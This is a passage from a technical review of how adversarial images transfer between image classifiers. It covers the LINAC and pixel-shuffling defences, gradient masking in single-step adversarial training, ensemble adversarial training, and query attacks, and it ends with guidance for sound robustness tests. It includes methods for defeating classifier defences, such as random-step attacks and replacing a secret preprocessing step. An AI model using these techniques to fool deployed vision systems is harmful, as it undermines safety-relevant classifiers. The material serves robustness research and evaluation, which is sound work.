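The best evidence on sources comes from *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022). Its defence, LINAC, fits a small neural network to each picture and gives the classifier that network's internal values instead of the pixels. A secret number sets the small network's starting weights, so an attacker cannot reproduce the conversion exactly. The classifier has no adversarial training.

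Rusu and colleagues attacked LINAC with adversarial CIFAR-10 images generated on other models. They ran four attacks from each source model and counted an image as correct only if LINAC classified it correctly under all four.

| Source | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Standard | 81.9% | 86.1% |
| L-infinity-trained, radius 8/255 | 55.0% | 79.4% |
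| L2-trained, radius 0.5 | 39.2% | 71.9% |

The L2-trained source did the most damage under both limits. It beat the L-infinity-trained source with each of the four attacks, though the margin for one attack was only half a point. A second defence, which shuffles pixels within small blocks in a secret order, was also more vulnerable to attacks from robust sources. It kept 60.7% accuracy against L-infinity attacks from a standard source, but only 30.6% and 21.2% against those from the two robust sources.

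The L2-trained source may have had an advantage for L-infinity attacks because it was easier to fool. In Croce and Hein's tests, the large L2-trained network kept 43.1% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 65.6% for its L-infinity-trained counterpart. If Rusu and colleagues used similar sources, more of the attacks would have succeeded on the L2-trained source itself.

That explanation does not work for L2 attacks. The L2-trained network should be harder to fool at 0.5 (Croce and Hein's figures are 81.7% and 66.9%), yet its examples still transferred better. L2 training at this small radius may leave a network relying on more of the fragile features that standard networks use, which would fit the advantage that mildly robust sources had in Springer and colleagues' experiments.

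Architecture is a simpler explanation, and the test cannot rule it out. The L2-trained source was a WideResNet-70-16, the same design as LINAC's classifier, while the L-infinity-trained source was a deeper WideResNet-106-16. Because the target had no adversarial training, the result concerns which robust source works best against such a defence, not whether attacks transfer between two robust models.

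Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, tested two robust ResNet-34 models with different training. They trained one against L2 perturbations of 2, and the other against perturbations of up to 2 in the main object and up to 20 in the background, where people are less likely to notice them. The second model usually resisted examples made on either the first model or a standard one. The test set had only 100 pictures from ten ImageNet classes.

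This resistance is not very surprising, because the second model was trained against perturbations that include every L2 perturbation of size 2, and so cover the first model's threat model. It would be more informative to test two models whose threat models each include perturbations the other excludes, such as L-infinity 8/255 and L2 0.5.

RobustBench includes both L-infinity-trained and L2-trained networks that could be used to test this, but Croce and colleagues do not report any results for attacks transferred between the two types.

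### What experiment would settle the question?

A full test could train one CIFAR-10 architecture in five ways: with standard training, and with adversarial training separately against L-infinity, L2, L1, and rotation-and-shift perturbations. Training three networks each way, from different starting weights, would give 15 networks. The tester would attack each network with all four kinds of perturbation at three sizes and measure how often the resulting images fool each of the other 14, which gives 2,520 transfer rates. Repeating part of the test with a second architecture would show whether the pattern depends on the architecture.

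A fair comparison between sources uses the same norm, limit, attack and images for each. Even then, some sources may produce longer perturbations. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, found that several attacks transferred better partly because their perturbations were 70% to 130% longer in L2 at the same L-infinity limit. Testers should therefore report the L2 length of the finished perturbations, and preferably also compare sources at equal L2 lengths.

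Attacks need to be tested at several sizes because an L2 limit has no exact equivalent in L-infinity. Kang and colleagues suggest starting at a size so small that training against it hardly affects clean accuracy, and ending where the attack greatly lowers even a robust model's accuracy or begins to confuse people. In one comparison they deliberately used unequal ranges of sizes, which made L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than in the full results.

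Each result would also need to be divided by the accuracy drop that a white-box attack causes on the same network, which is the upper limit for a transferred attack. If a transferred L-infinity attack caused 40% of that drop in each of Croce and Hein's small networks, the L2-trained network would lose 25 percentage points of accuracy and the L-infinity-trained one only 14.

The perturbation in a rotation attack consists of only an angle and two shifts, so an attacker can try all the combinations in a fine grid, as Tramèr and Boneh did. With so few choices, a rotation that fools one model may well fool another by chance. An extra baseline of random rotations within the same limits would show how much of the transfer comes from choosing rotations that fool the source model.

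Croce and Hein's fine-tuning would make a first version of this test faster to run. One pass over the training data took about 160 seconds with a PreAct ResNet-18, so three passes could adapt an existing robust network to another norm in about eight minutes. Networks fine-tuned from the same original would probably share more weaknesses than networks trained separately, so the test should include pairs with different origins.

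If normalised transfer were about as strong between models trained against different norms as between models trained against the same norm, that would suggest that robust models share weaknesses whatever perturbations they trained on. If it were as weak as transfer from standard models, each kind of training would seem to leave its own weaknesses. The answer would matter for a defence that runs an L-infinity-trained and an L1-trained model side by side and rejects pictures on which they disagree. Weak transfer would help this defence against an attacker who used only one of the models as a source, but an attacker could also search for a single perturbation that fools both.

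## What does resistance to transferred attacks prove about a defence?

Resistance to transferred attacks doesn't prove that a defence is strong. The model may be robust, or the source models may just have different weaknesses. A transfer test can still prove that a defence is weak, because every transferred example that fools a model is a real adversarial example against it. Examples made on standard models rarely fool adversarially trained ones, even when white-box attacks do, so a test that uses only standard source models can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

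### How can a model learn to weaken the attack?

Alexey Kurakin and colleagues made an early mistake of this kind with Inception v3, an ImageNet network that they trained on one-step attacks. It resisted one-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Since multi-step attacks transferred poorly between models, the researchers concluded that the network should be safe from attackers who had no access to it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which Kurakin co-wrote with Tramèr and others, showed that this was wrong.

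Single-step training lowers the loss on the example $x_{\text{one}}$ that a one-step attack produces. A model can achieve this by becoming robust, so that no allowed perturbation raises the loss much. But it can also reach a state in which

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{one}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x', y)$$

Here the one-step example is harmless, although much worse examples exist within the same limit. Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum. It can occur because the model's weights determine both its answers and the gradient that the attack follows. Training can therefore succeed through a form of gradient masking, in which it reshapes the loss near each picture so that following the gradient leads to a harmless example.

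Measurements on Inception v3 fit this account. At a budget of 16/256, a one-step attack reached 19% of the loss of a multi-step attack on the standard network, but only 7% on the single-step-trained version. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the network had not become less sensitive to small changes.

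The table shows error rates under the same one-step attack, made either on the target itself or on a standard Inception v4.

| Target | Clean error | White-box attack | Attack from Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v3, single-step-trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, single-step-trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% |

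On the single-step-trained Inception v3, the white-box attack added 4.6 points of error and the transferred attack added 14.3. Normalised transfer is therefore about 3.1, and it is 7 for the single-step-trained Inception-ResNet.

A ratio above 1 means that the white-box search failed, because an attacker with full access to the target could also have used the transferred example. The ratio does not show why the search failed. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, a one-step white-box attack was also less effective than a transferred one on a standard network, whose training did not reward making attacks fail. Whatever the cause, the white-box result is not evidence of robustness.

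Tramèr and colleagues also found a cheap way around the masking. Their attack takes a random step of size $\alpha$ before it computes the gradient:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\right)$$

where $z$ is random noise. With $\alpha$ set to half the budget, the random step raised the single-step-trained Inception v3's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that took two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so the gradient at the original picture was a worse guide than a random direction.

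### What did ensemble adversarial training fix?

Ensemble adversarial training uses other models to generate some of the adversarial examples it trains on. Tramèr and colleagues replaced half the pictures in each batch with one-step adversarial examples. For each batch, they generated these examples on a network picked at random from the one being trained and two or three standard networks that were already trained. Training the new network could not change the gradients of the already trained ones, so it could not weaken the examples made on them.

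They tested the results with 20 attacks transferred from standard networks that were not used in the training. The last column gives the error under the most successful of these attacks.

| Target | Clean error | White-box one-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, single-step-trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble-trained with three other networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
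| Inception-ResNet v2, single-step-trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble-trained | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training cut the damage from the worst transferred attack by about half, from 18.8 points to 9.2 for Inception v3 and from 14.7 to 6.8 for Inception-ResNet. It also reduced the masking, but white-box attacks with several steps, or with a random first step, fooled the ensemble-trained networks about as often as they fooled the single-step-trained ones. The ensemble-trained networks are therefore not robust, even though they resist attacks transferred from standard models.

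The theory behind the method has the same limit. Tramèr and colleagues prove a bound on the error from future transferred attacks, but it holds only if those attacks are, on average, not much stronger than the ones used in training. Their ImageNet tests of ensemble-trained networks used standard models as the source of the attacks, except for a check between two ensemble-trained networks, which found little transfer.

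A defence with high average accuracy can still do badly against particular attacks. In an early round of a 2017 competition, the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet came first of 70 entries, with an average accuracy of 95.3% over all the submitted attacks. A different defence won the final round with the same average, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks. Another entry, which randomly altered each picture before passing it to the ensemble-trained network, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack.

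### Which targets do attack papers call "adversarially trained"?

Tramèr and colleagues released their competition network, and ensemble-trained networks became common targets in papers on transfer attacks. These papers often call them simply "adversarially trained". A high success rate against them shows that an attack can defeat a defence built on one-step adversarial examples, often with a perturbation budget of 16/255. It provides little evidence about models trained against multi-step attacks.

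Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, list the experiments behind ten leading explanations of transfer. Three used targets trained against single-step attacks, two used targets trained against PGD, and five used no defended target. In their tests with a perturbation limit of 4/255, LGV attacks from a standard source model fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 90.1% of images and a robust ResNet-50 on 2.9%.

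The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues has a target labelled "AT", for adversarial training, and cites *Fast is Better than Free* by Wong, Rice and Kolter for it. That paper's method trains on adversarial examples made with one gradient step from a random starting point. Models trained this way can resist multi-step attacks, and the random start makes gradient masking less likely but doesn't rule it out. Tramèr and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit network in a similar way, and it classified over 90% of pictures correctly under the attack used in training but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD. The "AT" target therefore belongs with the single-step-trained models, and its white-box accuracy would show how robust it is.

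The benchmark's success rates against this target also seem to include clean errors, which are images the model misclassifies without any attack, since the rates never fall below 39.3% across dozens of attacks. If clean errors account for about 39 points, the strongest attack, OPS, scores 60.9% but adds only about 22 points. MEF, the best of the attacks that alter the gradient, scores 47.6% and adds about 8. These effects are substantial at 16/255, but much smaller than the raw rates.

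### How much can the choice of source change the verdict?

LINAC, the defence that converts each picture using a secret number, kept only 39.2% accuracy against L-infinity attacks transferred from an L2-trained source model. But when Rusu and colleagues ran AutoAttack alone on a standard source model with the same budget, LINAC kept 92.8%, almost its clean accuracy, so a tester who ran only that attack would have found almost no weakness.

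The best source model for attacking a defence is hard to guess, so a tester needs to try several kinds. Rusu and colleagues trained ten LINAC models with different secret numbers from the target's, which an attacker might expect to be the best sources. Even together, these left the target with 75.6% accuracy, while all 23 sources in the study combined reduced it to 37.0%.

They then designed an attack for defences with a secret conversion step. The attacker replaces the secret step with a new network and trains it, keeping the classifier's weights fixed, until the two together label ordinary pictures correctly. The attacker can then use the gradients of the combined model. This attack lowered LINAC's accuracy to 35.3%, only slightly below the result from the 23 sources.

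The same study also tested a pixel-shuffling defence, and transferred attacks missed far more of its weakness. With an L2 limit of 0.5, the defence still seemed to have about 69% accuracy after transfer tests that included robust source models, but an attack designed specifically for it reduced its accuracy to zero.

The choice of source model also affects query attacks, which submit many altered pictures to the target and track how its scores change. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, used a source model to choose which changes to try. Their attack computes a direction that should shift the source's outputs in a randomly chosen way. It then tries a small step in that direction, or the opposite one, on the target, and keeps the step if the target's loss rises. The table shows results against a robust ResNeXt-101 on ImageNet.

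| Source used to choose directions | Success rate | Average queries | Median L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 2,824 | 6.38 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 80.0% | 4,337 | 10.15 |
| Robust ResNet-152 | 98.0% | 1,066 | 4.93 |
| Both | 98.0% | 1,304 | 5.62 |

Using the standard source was worse than using no source, probably because the changes it produced had little effect on the robust target. Against a standard target, by contrast, four standard sources cut the average number of queries from 909 to 242. The robust source came from the same developers as the robust target, which may have made it more effective. Tashiro and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained can use both kinds of source with only a small loss in performance.

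Djilani and colleagues compared standard and robust versions of the same wide network as sources of adversarial examples. Against a leading robust model, Swin-L, the GHOST attack succeeded on 0.5% of pictures with the standard source and 8.2% with the robust one. The success rate of BASES, which combines several sources and queries the target, rose from 1.3% to 12.6% when its sources included robust models. Robust sources raised the success rate by about 6.4 percentage points on average across all attacks and robust targets, but lowered it by about 35 points against a standard ResNet-50.

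The same tests show that resistance to transferred attacks does not imply resistance to query-based attacks. The Square attack, which queries the target model and uses no source model, fooled Swin-L on 8.7% of images, while no attack that relied on standard source models exceeded 1.3%.

Fenaux and colleagues estimate how much tests understate the threat when they use only standard source models. On CIFAR-10, the most damaging attack from the median robust source added 3.73 times as much error to robust targets as the most damaging attack from a standard source. On ImageNet, the factor is 2.2 for robust targets alone and 2.15 assuming the defender sometimes uses a standard model.

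Neither factor can be used as a general correction for older results, because the gap varies greatly between attacks. For AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 it is eightfold, from 1.59 points to 12.77. Also, both factors apply to robust targets, whereas a standard target would usually give the opposite result.

### Does it help to keep the defence secret?

Fenaux and colleagues use their game between attacker and defender to ask whether a defender should reveal if a model is robust. The cost of revealing it follows from the exact error rates for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet:

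| | Standard target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard source | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Robust source | 34.84% | 36.41% |

The defender does best by choosing at random, using a standard model with a probability $p$ that makes both sources equally good for the attacker:

$$58.16\,p + 30.01\,(1-p) = 34.84\,p + 36.41\,(1-p)$$

This gives $p = 6.40/29.72 \approx 0.215$, so the best mix uses a standard model 21.5% of the time. The error rate is then 36.07% whichever source the attacker picks. A defender who announces a robust model and always uses it has an error rate of 36.41%, so the announcement adds 0.34 points to the error rate.

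The announcement hurts the defender only because Fenaux and colleagues let the defender announce a single kind of model. A defender could instead publish the 21.5% mix, and the error rate would stay at 36.07%, because neither source could raise it further. The defender would only need to keep secret which model it randomly picks for each picture.

Even the small benefit of mixing comes from the standard models' higher clean accuracy. The error rates in the table include clean errors, which average 24.22% for standard models and 28.34% for robust ones. If we subtract these, attacks from a robust source add 10.62 points of error to a standard target and 8.07 to a robust one, while attacks from a standard source add 33.94 points to a standard target and 1.67 to a robust one. By this measure, the robust model does better against both sources, so there is no reason to mix.

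The game also assumes that someone attacks every picture. If attackers altered only one picture in ten, a standard model would make fewer errors in total than a robust one, even against attacks from the source that is worst for the standard model (27.6% versus 28.5%). A defender might still prefer the robust model if errors caused by an attacker do more harm than ordinary ones.

Across nine attacks and two datasets, announcing the defence weakened it in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, announcing the defence weakened it by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security. Their results support this, but the effect they measured is very small.

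Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography, is that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a secret key. Rusu and colleagues test LINAC this way, hiding only the secret number. The game gives a good reason to apply the rule here too, because an attacker who knows nothing and always uses a robust source causes an error rate of at least 34.84%, only 1.2 points below the 36.07% of the best mix. Hiding the kind of defence therefore protects very little, while publishing it lets other researchers find flaws, as they did with the pixel-shuffling defence.

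Keeping a model's weights private is a useful extra barrier against attacks. Djilani and colleagues found that white-box AutoAttack fooled Swin-L on 26% of pictures, about twice the best rate they report for an attack without access to the weights. But someone may leak the weights, or the developer may later release them, so a claim that the model itself is robust should be based on tests in which the attacker has the weights.

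### What should a sound transfer test report?

The errors in these studies suggest what a reader needs in order to interpret a transfer result:

- **How each model was trained.** "Adversarially trained" can mean one-step, ensemble or multi-step training, so the report should give the number of attack steps, the norm and the training radius.
- **Clean accuracy, and how the test handles clean errors.** Wang, Zheng and colleagues use only pictures that every model in the comparison classifies correctly. Otherwise, the report should give the error that the attack adds.
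- **White-box results at the same budget.** These should come from a multi-step attack with several random starts, along with an attack that uses no gradients. If a transferred attack does better, the white-box attack has missed something and the tester should strengthen it.
- **Results for each source separately.** The sources should include standard models and robust ones with different architectures and training norms. For an unusual defence they should also include models with a similar defence.
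- **The success rate on each source.** An attack that fails on its own source reveals little about the target.
- **The combined result as well as the average.** A picture should count as safe only if the target classifies it correctly under every attack from every source. If two sources each fool a model on 10% of pictures, an attacker who can use both may succeed on anything from 10% to 20%.
- **More than one attack budget.** A large budget can favour robust sources and can also change what the picture shows.
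- **The number of pictures.** If an attack fails on all 500 pictures in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.7%.
- **What the attacker may know and do.** The report should say whether the attacker can query the target, and which parts of the defence stay secret. If the defence relies on a secret, the tester should also design an attack to get around it, since ordinary transferred attacks may miss the weakness completely.
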